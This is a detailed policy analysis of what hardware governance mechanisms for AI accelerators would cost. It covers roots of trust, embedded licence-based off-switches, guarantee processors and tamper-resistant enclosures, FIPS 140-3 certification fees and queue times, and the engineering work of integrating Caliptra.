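The 1 mm² block adds about 0.2% to the silicon cost of the large die and 1.1% to that of the small one. On a 10 mm² accelerator for a camera, it would add about 10%, or $0.30 on a $3 die. Camera chips often use older processes, on which wafers are cheaper but the block takes up more room.

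Infineon expected secure programming to add $3 to the cost of each chip, which is more than any of these sums, so putting the key into a chip can cost more than the silicon that protects it. Caliptra is open source, but integrating and verifying it takes engineering time.

### Embedded security blocks

A root of trust identifies the chip but does not stop anyone from using it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small locks across the die. Each lock starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the lock increases its allowance, which falls by one with every operation.

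When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops a small but essential circuit, such as a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. It has about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. At average density, they would occupy 4 mm² and cost about $6 per chip.

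Assuming average density likely understates the blocks' area, because they consist mostly of logic, which is less tightly packed than the memory that holds many of a GPU's transistors. The chip also needs wiring to carry random numbers out of the blocks and licences back in. With 128-bit numbers, 10,000 blocks would send out only 160 kilobytes per round, but the wires must reach every block. If looser packing and wiring doubled the area, the cost would be $12.

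The main design saves money on provisioning because its blocks only check signatures. They need only the public key built into the circuit, so the vendor has no secrets to install. However, Petrie recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. With a built-in key, each batch would need at least one new mask, the template the factory uses to print a layer of the chip.

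He would also include other types of block in case attackers defeat the main type. Some would hold a secret key in fuses, so the vendor would again have to provision keys. If 1,000 blocks each held a 256-bit key, the vendor would have to program and record 256,000 secret bits per chip. The silicon would still be cheap, but testing each chip would take longer.

### A guarantee processor and its enclosure

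An off-switch can't detect what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. It might, for example, repeat a random sample of the calculations to confirm that the accelerator did what its owner claimed. A secure enclosure would protect the guarantee processor from physical tampering.

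They count 192 compute units in a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and suggest making the processor powerful enough to recheck one of them, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. If the processor also took up 0.5% of the area of the B200's two dies, it would occupy 8.3 mm² and cost about $12.50. A simple processor that outsiders can audit may compute less per square millimetre than a GPU, so the true area and cost could be higher. One of their options for guarding against a hidden flaw is to use several processors from different manufacturers and compare the results. Three would cost about $37.50 at the same rate.

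Processors from different manufacturers would have to be separate pieces of silicon, mounted in the package or on the circuit board. Adding a piece to the package creates another chance for assembly to fail, and a failure also destroys the logic dies and memory, which together cost $3,800 in a B200 according to Epoch AI. If an extra piece lowered the assembly success rate from 80% to 79%, the cost per working chip would rise by about $60 ($3,800 ÷ 0.79 − $3,800 ÷ 0.80), nearly five times the cost of one processor's silicon.

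A vendor could avoid adding silicon by reusing a processor already on the die. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10–40 small RISC-V cores. But outsiders would have less reason to trust this approach, because it would be harder for them to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than to verify a dedicated processor with a published design.

The enclosure is likely to cost much more than the processor. Breaking into a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, usually with a battery, and disables the accelerator when somebody breaks in. It can do this by keeping large capacitors charged and discharging them through the chip.

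An enclosure that protects a chip from tampering must let heat out, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, it needs openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could try to use. Petrie and Aarne suggest blocking the line of sight through the openings with metal-coated foam, or sealing a liquid loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat through the wall. The few tamper-responsive enclosures with the top FIPS 140 rating protect cryptographic coprocessors, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of an enclosure that must handle this much heat.

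Restricting repairs may cost more than the enclosure. Suppose that nobody may open the enclosure and that a hypothetical 1% of accelerators develop a fault each year that a technician could normally fix. Over five years, owners would write off about 5% of their chips. At $20,000 per chip, the loss would average about $1,000 for every chip they bought, or 80 times the cost of one guarantee processor. Supervised repairs would avoid much of this loss, but someone would have to watch each repair and reseal the enclosure.

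A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but it puts more hardware behind one seal. With 72 accelerators and the same 1% failure rate, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail in the first year. The owner could include spares, but four for every 72 working chips would cost about $1,100 per working chip, slightly more than the write-offs.

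Spares also work better for some vendors than for others. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the accelerators communicate through central switches, so the system can more easily work around a failed accelerator. Google connects its TPUs in a grid, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. A universal mandate for sealed enclosures could therefore cost two vendors different amounts even if their chips had the same price and failure rate.

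### Room on the die, timing and power

The silicon cost estimates assume the die can grow. But lithography machines can expose only about 858 mm² at once, and the largest accelerators are close to that limit. A vendor with no room left would have to remove computing circuits. If buyers pay in proportion to speed, losing 0.5% of a $20,000 chip's speed would cost the vendor $100, compared with $6 for the silicon in the security blocks. This is a high estimate, because an 800 mm² die can still grow by 4 mm² and removing circuits doesn't always slow a chip in proportion.

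Lost clock speed could be just as expensive. A chip's slowest signal path limits its clock speed, and a lock on that path would slow it further. Petrie would put the blocks where a small delay wouldn't slow the clock, but he acknowledges that thousands of them could complicate the physical layout. A 1% reduction in clock speed would reduce the value of each chip by about $200, more than 30 times the cost of the blocks.

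The effect on manufacturing yield is smaller. At the defect rate used above, about one chip in 400 would have a defect in its 4 mm² of security blocks, and the $1.50 rate already includes that loss.

A mechanism can increase a chip's power use by a larger percentage than its area. *DataGuard* (2026) proposes tagging private training data inside an accelerator and adding noise to it. On a chip the size of Google's TPUv3, the smaller version of the mechanism adds 0.01% to the area and 0.07% to the power. The larger version adds 0.05% to the area and 0.1% to the power. For a 1,200-watt chip, 0.1% is 1.2 watts, or about 53 kilowatt-hours over five years of continuous use. At an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the buyer would pay about $4 for that electricity. A root of trust should use less, because it is mostly active when the chip starts.

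### Passing all data through a checking processor

The estimate is weakest for one version of the guarantee processor. In that version, Petrie and Aarne would route all data entering and leaving the accelerator through the processor or a component it controls, which they call an interlock. The interlock could read and encrypt everything that passed through, so the accelerator would exchange readable data only with approved chips.

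They estimate how much of an H100's computing power the encryption would need, assuming about 75 operations per byte. The answer depends on which connection the interlock guards:

| Connection | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| The chip's own external memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

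Dedicated circuits can encrypt memory traffic in far less die area than the 11% share of computing power would suggest. An extra 11% of the die, about 90 mm², would push the chip past the lithography limit. An encryption engine that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz handles 24 GB per second, so 125 engines could keep up with the memory. The module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* fits 64 engines and all its other circuits into 0.384 mm². If those engines are as fast as this example assumes, 125 would fit in less than 1 mm² and cost about $1.

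Memory protection also causes delay. *SeDA* (2025), which studies this protection for AI accelerators, points out that the chip must store and fetch codes showing that nobody has altered the data, which uses memory bandwidth the data needs. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data, for example, adds 12.5% to the traffic unless the designers find a way to avoid fetching it. The proposed design reduces the overhead by about 12% but doesn't eliminate it.

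Encrypting PCIe traffic, as the H100 already does, adds some delay. The interlock would also have to inspect the data, and nobody seems to know how much that would slow the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, says the published literature has not yet addressed how much passing all input and output through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

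Percentage overheads from neighbouring fields can understate the overhead on an ordinary accelerator. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, the security checks take about 2.8 milliseconds for each query to BERT-Base, a small language model, or less than 0.1% of the total time. The percentage is this low because the surrounding cryptography is so slow that each query takes more than 2.8 seconds. An ordinary accelerator can answer such a query in a few milliseconds, so the same delay would be a large part of the total.

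An estimate for an interlock should therefore list lost performance separately, at $200 for each 1% slowdown on a $20,000 chip. A 3% slowdown would cost $600 per chip, nearly 50 times as much as the silicon for one guarantee processor. Guarding only the network connection would probably slow the chip least, since that connection carries the least data and current network cards already encrypt up to 100 GB per second. However, the interlock would then monitor only the data the accelerator exchanged with the wider network, not the traffic between nearby GPUs.

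## Security certification and what it costs

The silicon for a root of trust costs very little, but a regulator that requires one also needs evidence that it protects the key, usually a certificate issued after an independent laboratory tests the design. Outside fees for one design are roughly $200,000, and a straightforward application now takes most of a year. A vendor that sells several thousand expensive chips can afford the fees. Certifying every vendor's designs at about the same time would be harder, because an office of about 15 people reviews all the test reports.

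The main North American standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, covers cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software that performs cryptography and that a laboratory tests as one unit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratories' reports and issue certificates through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). More than 1,000 modules hold an active certificate, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

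### Choosing a level before designing

FIPS 140-3 has four increasingly strict security levels and 11 areas of requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The areas include physical security, self-tests and key handling. A vendor has to pick a level before designing the chip, because the higher levels require physical parts that can't be added later in firmware.

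| Level | What the vendor has to build | What happens if someone opens the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, self-tests and production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | Also seals or coatings that show tampering, and separate roles for operators | An inspector can see the damage later |
| 3 | Also a strong enclosure or hard coating, and a login for each operator | The module erases its keys when a cover opens, or the attempt is likely to wreck it |
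| 4 | Also sensors on every side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | The module erases its keys, whichever side the attacker comes from |

FIPS 140 normally serves owners who want to keep secrets safe from outsiders. Under a governance mandate, the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Level 1 offers no physical protection against such an attack. It might be enough for location checks on customers the regulator mostly trusts, but a mandate meant to defeat smugglers would probably need Level 3 for physical security.

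A regulator wouldn't necessarily need to require Level 3 in every area. A module's overall rating is its lowest rating in any area, and the certificate lists the areas where it rates higher. Apple, for example, has submitted the key store in its own chips at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A regulator could ask for the same combination, so that vendors wouldn't have to support individual logins, which make little sense for a chip that mostly responds to servers.

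Only four devices held Level 4 certification in April 2025. A universal mandate at Level 4 would require every accelerator vendor to meet a standard that almost no vendor has met, and to do so around a chip that can give off more than a kilowatt of heat.

A wrong design choice is expensive to correct. In *Designing for FIPS 140-3*, the consultancy Corsec calls adding FIPS compliance to an existing product a common engineering failure. Its example is a team that picks an encryption mode the standard doesn't approve for that use and has to redesign its system once testing begins. Corsec has an interest in recommending early planning because it sells that service, but the advice is surely right for chips, because changing a circuit means manufacturing the chip again.

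### From the module boundary to the certificate

The vendor first defines the module's boundary, and the laboratory tests what is inside it and largely ignores the rest. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a slide deck from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, recommends the smallest usable boundary because a vendor gets no extra credit for a larger one.

The certification boundary on a chip can enclose only the security block. Micron, Samsung and Kioxia have all submitted such "sub-chip" modules for their storage products, so an accelerator vendor would not have to submit its whole processor for testing.

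Two sets of tests come before the main one. For the algorithms, NIST's server supplies inputs, the vendor runs its implementation on them, and the server checks the answers. For entropy, the vendor has to show that its random-number source is unpredictable enough by describing how it works and supplying many samples for statistical tests.

An accredited laboratory then tests the module as a whole and reviews its source code. Lawlor counted 23 such laboratories worldwide in October 2025. Hardware at Levels 2–4 also undergoes physical testing, which may mean shipping devices to the laboratory or bringing its staff on site.

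The laboratory sends its report to the CMVP, which reviews it in the stages set out in NIST's *Modules In Process*. NIST collects its fee, and reviewers check quickly for obvious problems. The report then waits for a full review. The reviewers send comments, and the laboratory and vendor answer them, sometimes with more tests, until both sides have settled every point. After a last check, the CMVP issues a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

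The entropy step can cause disproportionate trouble. In November 2025, the testing laboratory asked Geomys, a company that maintains cryptography for the Go programming language, for 300 million more samples (*Go and FIPS 140 November update*, 2025). By February 2026, the algorithm and functional tests were complete, but NIST wanted entropy data that the laboratory apparently hadn't requested, and the new test procedures didn't appear to be public (*Go and FIPS 140 February update*, 2026). Geomys couldn't submit its main report until it resolved this.

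NIST lists the resulting certificate as expiring on 12 November 2031, which implies it was issued in November 2026, about nine months after functional testing ended. Geomys was certifying software at Level 1, the easiest case. An accelerator vendor with its own random-number circuit would have to produce similar evidence, even if the circuit had only 70 transistors.

### What one certificate costs

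NIST's published fees for 2026 are the same as in 2025, but the Level 1 fee has doubled since October 2021, when it was $8,000.

| Submission | Fee | Surcharge for a complex or poor report |
|---|---|---|
| New module, Level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| New module, Level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| New entropy source | $5,500 | $1,500 |
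| Update to a validated module | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Vulnerability fix, rebranding, or moving a validated block to another chip | $2,500 | $1,000 |

The Level 4 fee is only $3,000 more than the Level 1 fee because NIST charges for reviewing the report. The levels differ much more in what the vendor builds and how hard the laboratory tries to break it.

A Level 3 block with its own entropy source would cost $23,000 in NIST fees. Most of the remaining cost goes to laboratories and consultants. In *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an analysis for the market-research firm ABI Research, Menting (2025) estimated that certification could easily cost more than $200,000 in total and take 18–30 months. Laboratories don't have a common price list, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) tells vendors to ask each one for its fees, so the $200,000 estimate rests on one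 analyst's knowledge of the market.

Menting was writing about hardware security modules, the stand-alone devices that protect keys for banks and certificate issuers and are usually certified at Level 3 or 4. A small block at Level 1 might cost less. But Menting estimates that testing quantum-resistant algorithms adds $100,000 or more. That estimate came less than a year after NIST published the algorithms, and the tests have probably become more routine since then.

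The vendor's own staff also have to write documents, build test software and answer comments. An estimate for one design over the five years of a certificate might look like this, with the engineer's time, the number of fixes and the laboratory's charge for each fix all assumed:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, consultants and NIST fees | $200,000 |
| One engineer for a year | $300,000 |
| Ten firmware fixes, each $2,500 to NIST and $20,000 to the laboratory | $225,000 |
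| **Total** | **$725,000** |

A vendor that sells a million chips would pay $0.73 per chip for certification. One that sells 5,000 would pay $145, or 0.7% of a $20,000 price, and one that sells 500 would pay $1,450, or about 7%. At 5,000 chips, certification costs nearly 100 times as much per chip as the silicon in a root of trust, which costs $1.50, but it fits within the strictest limit that Petrie and Aarne suggest for added cost. Level 4 would need a separate estimate because so few vendors have attempted it.

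### What happens when the vendor patches the firmware

A certificate applies to one exact firmware version (808bits, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, 2026). If the vendor fixes a bug inside the module's boundary, the new version has no certificate until the CMVP accepts it. The programme has separate, shorter routes for changes that don't affect security, fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities, and larger updates. The vendor still needs a laboratory to retest whatever the change affects.

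Many vendors seem not to update their validated modules. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on security engineer Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update for 324 (78%). Peter Hesse, a commenter on the post, blames the rules. He says that changing the code forces a vendor to queue again for a costly new validation, so it is cheaper to leave a bug unfixed.

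The 78% probably overstates the problem. Most FIPS 140-3 certificates are less than three years old, and some vendors submit a new version as a separate module instead of updating the old record. Hesse also leaves out the $2,500 route for vulnerability fixes. Even so, a vendor that patches monthly can't expect a certificate for every patch.

The need to recertify patched firmware matters more for a governance mechanism than for most products. Suppose a researcher publishes a bug that lets owners copy a chip's identity key. If the law allowed only certified firmware, the vendor would have to leave the bug unpatched while a laboratory and then the CMVP reviewed the fix. If it allowed any firmware the vendor had signed, the certificate would soon describe software that no chip was running. A workable rule might let the vendor release the patch at once and give it a fixed period, perhaps 90 days,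 to submit the change to a laboratory.

### The queue after September 2026

The wait for a reviewer has varied widely. In about 2015 it was generally under three months, according to slides from ICMC, the industry's conference on cryptographic modules. The change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 then overwhelmed the programme. By February 2024, about two years after the programme began accepting FIPS 140-3 reports for review, only 19 modules had finished, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The CMVP responded by introducing interim certificates for modules that had been waiting since before 2024. These certificates last two years instead of five.

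That didn't end the backlog. In July 2025 Menting put the wait at close to two years. On 24 September 2025, according to Lawlor, 243 modules were under test at laboratories and 236 were in process at the CMVP, with roughly 15 people to handle them. The programme had issued seven certificates in August and September. It planned faster, more focused reviews of simple modules, and hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

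It has largely succeeded. *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the CMVP's list archived by the sec-certs project, shows 205 modules in process on 15 August 2026, 15 of them waiting for a reviewer. NIST reported that the total had fallen to 181 by 30 November, with another 226 modules at laboratories. Between those dates, on 21 September, the old FIPS 140-2 certificates lapsed for new government purchases. Vendors who depended on them had good reason to rush in replacements, but the deadline left no visible backlog.

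The November list names 172 of its 181 modules. Only 13 were waiting for a review to begin:

| Stage on 30 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| Fee or final check | 6 |
| Laboratory correcting the report after a first look | 13 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 13 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 52 |
| CMVP checking the answers | 19 |

Nine of the 13 had joined the queue since late October. The other four are SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025, which suggests a problem with those products rather than a general delay. Laboratories or vendors needed to act next on 65 of the 172 modules, so the CMVP is no longer responsible for all of the waiting.

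Individual cases show the same improvement. A module in an Intel network chip joined the list in June 2025 and took 341 days to reach the final stage, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Sec-certs also records that a security block from Amazon's cloud hardware took 377 days, about 330 of them waiting. An encrypted drive from the storage company Apricorn took a little over five months. It entered the list on 31 March 2026, according to sec-certs, and Apricorn (2026) announced its Level 3 certificate on 10 September.

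The CMVP can take longer than five months, though. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. On 30 November the CMVP was still checking the answers to its comments. A simple module whose paperwork is ready would therefore take seven to eleven months, with two to four months for testing at Level 1, by Lawlor's estimate, and five to seven at the CMVP. Physical tests at the higher levels would take more time. Menting's estimate of 18–30 months was reasonable when the queue alone took nearly two years, but it is now too high for most applicants.

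### What a few hundred accelerator modules would add

The earlier example of 900 accelerator products sharing 300 designs can be compared with the rate at which the CMVP issues certificates. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in early December 2026. There were 19 in February 2024, so the programme has issued about 25 a month since then (835 ÷ 33).

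The recent pace may be faster. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5582 to 13 November, and Hurst lists certificate 5601 among those issued that month, so the CMVP issued at least 19 certificates in about 17 days, a rate of 33 a month.

The CMVP completes 25–33 modules a month, so 300 new ones would take up its entire output for 9–12 months, and it would still have its ordinary work to do. Its backlog shrank by 55 modules in the 14 months to November 2026, or about four a month, and by about seven a month from mid-August. If that is its only spare capacity, clearing 300 extra modules would take roughly three and a half to six and a half years. It would take less time if the rush to replace FIPS 140-2 certificates is over, because fewer ordinary reports would arrive, and more if accelerator vendors with no experience of FIPS submit poor reports.

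More reviewers would help, and the fees could pay for them. If about 15 people handle 300 modules a year, another 300 would need another 15. At $240,000 each, the figure the Congressional Budget Office used for export-control staff, they would cost $3.6 million, or $12,000 per module. NIST already charges more than that. Finding and training 15 specialists in a year would be harder than paying them. Automation may reduce the number needed. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, describe a project in which laboratories submit test evidence in a form that software can check. They acknowledge that review has historically struggled to keep pace with the volume of modules.

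Reusing certified parts would save more. If 60 vendors each certified one security block and moved it to their other designs, the CMVP would receive 60 full reports and 240 requests, at $2,500 each, to move a validated block to another chip. If many of the 60 licensed their block from the same few suppliers, the number of full reports would fall further. But companies that share a design may still file separately. The CMVP lists several modules with identical names under both Google and Intel, including the Inline Crypto Engine and the Look-aside Cryptography and Compression Engine.

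Requests to approve patches could eventually outnumber the original applications. If each of the 300 designs needed two vulnerability fixes a year, vendors would file 600 requests annually, twice the number of certificates the CMVP now issues. Each request would take far less work than a new module but would still need to be reviewed.

### What a certificate would not show

FIPS 140-3 tests cryptography. For an accelerator that answers location pings and stops when its licence runs out, the laboratory would check the signature algorithm, the random numbers, and how the module stores and erases its keys. It would not check whether the servers place the chip in the right country, whether the licence counter falls as the chip works, or whether the chip stops when the counter reaches zero. An accelerator could therefore contain a certified module that has no effect on its processor.

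The boundary also leaves out code that the module depends on. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, a widely used program that starts embedded devices. Several certified modules rely on a version of it, and some use it to help verify the firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly found exploitable flaws in how U-Boot reads a firmware image before and around the signature check, although the signature mathematics was sound. Hurst discloses that he advises Binarly. If an accelerator's boundary is drawn tightly to save money, it may likewise exclude the boot code that attestation relies on.

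A certificate doesn't establish how owners run the device, either. 808bits reports that a sales engineer at a maker of hardware security modules said over 90% of customers who bought the certified version turned FIPS mode off. This is one person's account of one company's customers. A regulator could guard against owners doing the same with AI chips by requiring the chip's attestation to include its operating mode. Certification also doesn't guarantee that the cryptography is free of flaws. Certified TPMs (security chips for PCs) later turned out to have a serious one.

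A regulator would therefore need a second set of tests for the governance functions, and no standard set exists yet. Writing one would take time, and laboratories would have to learn it before they could test chips against it.

### Other certification schemes

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, comes closer to what a mandate would need. A regulator or industry group can write a profile of the functions that a type of product must have, and laboratories then test products against it. A profile for accelerators could include licence counters and shut-off circuits. Vendors can also reuse earlier work. A chip's evaluation counts towards that of a product containing it, and Lawlor notes that FIPS certificates and algorithm tests serve as evidence in Common Criteria. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports seek the higher assurance levels, which usually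 require more documentation, time and money than FIPS.

The European Union has its own version, EUCC, which began operating in February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and its certificates last up to five years. EUCC would be an additional expense for a vendor selling in both markets unless the American regulator accepted it.

Two lighter schemes come from the market for connected devices. SESIP, which the industry body GlobalPlatform publishes, has five levels and lets a device maker rely on certificates for the parts it buys. PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm helped to found, has a questionnaire at its first level and limits the laboratory's time to about 25 days at its second. At an assumed $2,000 a day, that would cost about $50,000, a quarter of Menting's figure for FIPS. The limit makes the price predictable, but an attacker with a smuggled $20,000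 accelerator could spend much longer than 25 days trying to break it.

OCP S.A.F.E. is the only one of these schemes that industry designed specifically for data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project, an association of large data-centre operators and their suppliers, approves independent reviewers, who examine a device's firmware and publish a short signed report that identifies the version by its hash. The vendor pays for one review instead of a separate audit for each large customer, and when the vendor patches the firmware, the reviewer can concentrate on the changes. Vendors also don't have to wait in a government queue. But the vendor chooses and pays the reviewer, so a regulator might want to appoint reviewers itself or repeat a sample of their work.

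For a root-of-trust mandate, the cheapest credible combination is probably a FIPS certificate for a block that many vendors share, plus a firmware review of this kind for each vendor's own code. An enforcement-hardware mandate would more likely need a Common Criteria profile, because FIPS testing does not cover the circuit that stops the chip.

### FIPS 140 as a precedent

FIPS 140 shows that hundreds of companies can have their cryptography tested against one standard, and that makers of complex chips can isolate a small block for testing. But it is seriously limited as evidence about a universal mandate, because it binds government agencies and affects vendors only through what those agencies buy. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, so an agency that has to encrypt data must buy a validated module. A company that doesn't want to pay for validation can give up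 those sales and keep selling to other customers.

Because certification is voluntary, vendors tend to apply only when they expect to recover the cost. If certification costs $725,000, a vendor that makes $5,000 profit on each chip needs at least 145 extra sales to government customers to break even. A vendor that expects 1,000 extra sales will apply, while a startup that expects ten won't. The companies with certificates are therefore the ones that could best afford them, and their experience understates what certification would cost the rest. Under a universal mandate, the startup would have to pay for certification or stop selling accelerators.

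The choice also makes delay tolerable. OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the internet, released a version with quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate in November 2026, a gap Hurst puts at about 19 months. Ordinary users could use the new version in the meantime, and only customers who needed validated cryptography had to wait. If a law forbade selling an accelerator without a certificate, a similar delay would cost the vendor all sales of that chip for perhaps half the time it is competitive.

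A backlog would hurt some vendors more than others. Menting observed in 2025 that the slow queue gave an advantage to the few makers of hardware security modules that already had certificates, at least in early government purchases. A universal mandate would extend that advantage to the entire accelerator market. Companies that already have certification staff and laboratory contracts would most likely be first in line. These include AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, which all have modules on the CMVP's recent lists.

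When its queue became intolerable, the CMVP issued two-year interim certificates so that vendors didn't have to wait for full ones. A universal mandate could go further and let vendors sell their chips once an accredited laboratory had tested the block, with the government's review to follow. The regulator would sometimes discover a flaw after thousands of chips had shipped. It could require a firmware fix for some flaws, but if the flaw was in the silicon, it would have to tolerate the chips or recall them.

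## Design work and time to market

A vendor whose chips have no root of trust would need roughly five to ten engineer-years to add one. That would cost $1.6–$3.1 million in salaries, and five years of upkeep would about double the total. Timing can matter more than these costs. A vendor that learns of the rule at the start of a design can fit most of the work into its normal schedule, but one that learns of it just before the design goes to the factory could launch seven to ten months late.

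### The work and the hours

The vendor first designs its own block, licenses one from a company such as Rambus, or adopts the open-source Caliptra design. Engineers then connect it to the rest of the chip. The block has to start before the processors it checks, so it needs its own place in the power-up sequence, with a clock, memory, a source of random numbers and access to the fuses. It also needs a signal when somebody tries to debug the chip, so that it can erase its secrets first.

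The vendor then has to make the chip hash each firmware program before running it and pass the result to the root of trust. An accelerator may run separate firmware for memory, networking and power management. If the vendor doesn't have the chip hash one of these programs, the chip's attestation will look the same whether or not someone has altered that program.

Meanwhile, other engineers verify the design by simulating it and then running it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The vendor also has to prepare the factory to install keys, build a service that publishes certificates and revokes those of compromised chips, and keep staff to fix bugs for as long as customers use the chips.

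| Step | Engineer-months (estimated) | Cost at $25,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a block and plan the work | 3–6 | $75,000–$150,000 |
| Connect it to boot, fuses, debug and reset | 16–32 | $400,000–$800,000 |
| Write firmware | 12–24 | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Verify the design | 16–32 | $400,000–$800,000 |
| Set up provisioning at the factory | 9–18 | $225,000–$450,000 |
| Build the attestation service | 6–12 | $150,000–$300,000 |
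| **Total before launch** | **62–124** | **$1.55–$3.1 million** |
| Patches and attestation service for five years | 60–120 | $1.5–$3 million |

All the hours are estimates. The best guide is the *Caliptra Integration Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra. It lists about 70 requirements for vendors that use the block. If each takes one or two engineer-weeks to implement and document, connecting the block takes 16–32 engineer-months. The table includes the same amount of time for verification, because chip teams commonly spend at least as much time checking a design as writing it. The upkeep row is based on one or two full-time engineers. The other rows are rougher, and a vendor's own records would be a better source.

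A fuse block and noise source suited to the factory's process, an outside code review, and secure equipment for handling keys might add $500,000–$1 million. That brings the total to about $3.6–$7.1 million, before any licence fee for a commercial block. A vendor that sells a million chips would pay about $4–$7 per chip. One that sells 5,000 would pay $710–$1,420 per chip, or 3.6–7.1% of a $20,000 price. That is five to ten times its certification cost.

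### What Caliptra supplies

A vendor that uses Caliptra does not have to design the most delicate parts itself. The project releases its firmware and its RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, free, under a licence that allows commercial use. Its 2025 slides also list emulators, simulators, an FPGA version and sample firmware for integrators. The published code comes with test benches, which feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check the outputs, and with formal verification of some cryptographic circuits, which uses mathematical proof to cover cases that a simulation might miss.

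Outsiders have also looked for flaws in Caliptra. Microsoft hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine version 0.9 in August and September 2023 (*Public Report*, 2023). The review covered the boot code in permanent memory, the first program it loads and the services that run afterwards. Among other things, the reviewers looked for ways to bypass the firmware checks, leak the chip's secret or drop a measurement unnoticed. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out in October.

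The review came before the project released version 1.0 the following February. That timing was useful because a vendor can replace ordinary firmware after selling a chip, but a flaw in permanent memory stays in every chip made from the same masks. A vendor that wrote its own block would have to pay for a similar review and should expect it to find flaws.

A vendor may launch a chip with a version that the project has already replaced, because a chip takes about three years to develop and the project released four versions between February 2024 and September 2025. The original core measured firmware and signed reports, but relied on other hardware for updates and recovery. Version 2.0 added an optional subsystem with a controller for the vendor's own firmware, a fuse controller, and a controller that tracks whether the chip is in manufacturing, production or debug. A vendor starting from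 nothing would probably want the subsystem, even though it takes up more space on the chip.

Anyone may use and contribute to the Caliptra design, but a technical committee made up of its founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) governs it and licenses the name. All four companies design AI accelerators, so a law that required Caliptra by name would let them set terms for their competitors. A regulator would do better to specify the functions and accept any block that performs them.

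### What Caliptra leaves to the vendor

The project's main specification excludes physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, certification, fitting the design to a factory's process, and testing and initialising finished chips, all of which take specialist work.

The published code contains placeholders for small circuits that differ from factory to factory, and the vendor has to replace them with the factory's versions. Some of the placeholders belong to duplicate logic that protects against deliberate faults. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual attack, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that unauthorised firmware passes. Repeating the check makes this harder. But design software tends to remove duplicate logic as redundant, so engineers have to mark the duplicates and then compare the finished circuit with the original code to confirm they're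 still there.

The vendor also has to hide a 256-bit key in the circuit itself to unscramble the seed for the identity key, which is stored in each chip's fuses. Some vendors can derive the 256-bit key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. The rest add it to the design just before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and have to keep it secret from most of their own staff.

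Factory testers normally link a chip's storage cells into long chains so that they can read every value, but the vendor has to keep the secret key out of those chains. Before such a test begins, the chip must also send the block a warning signal for 5,000 clock cycles (12.5 microseconds at 400 MHz) so that the block can erase its secrets.

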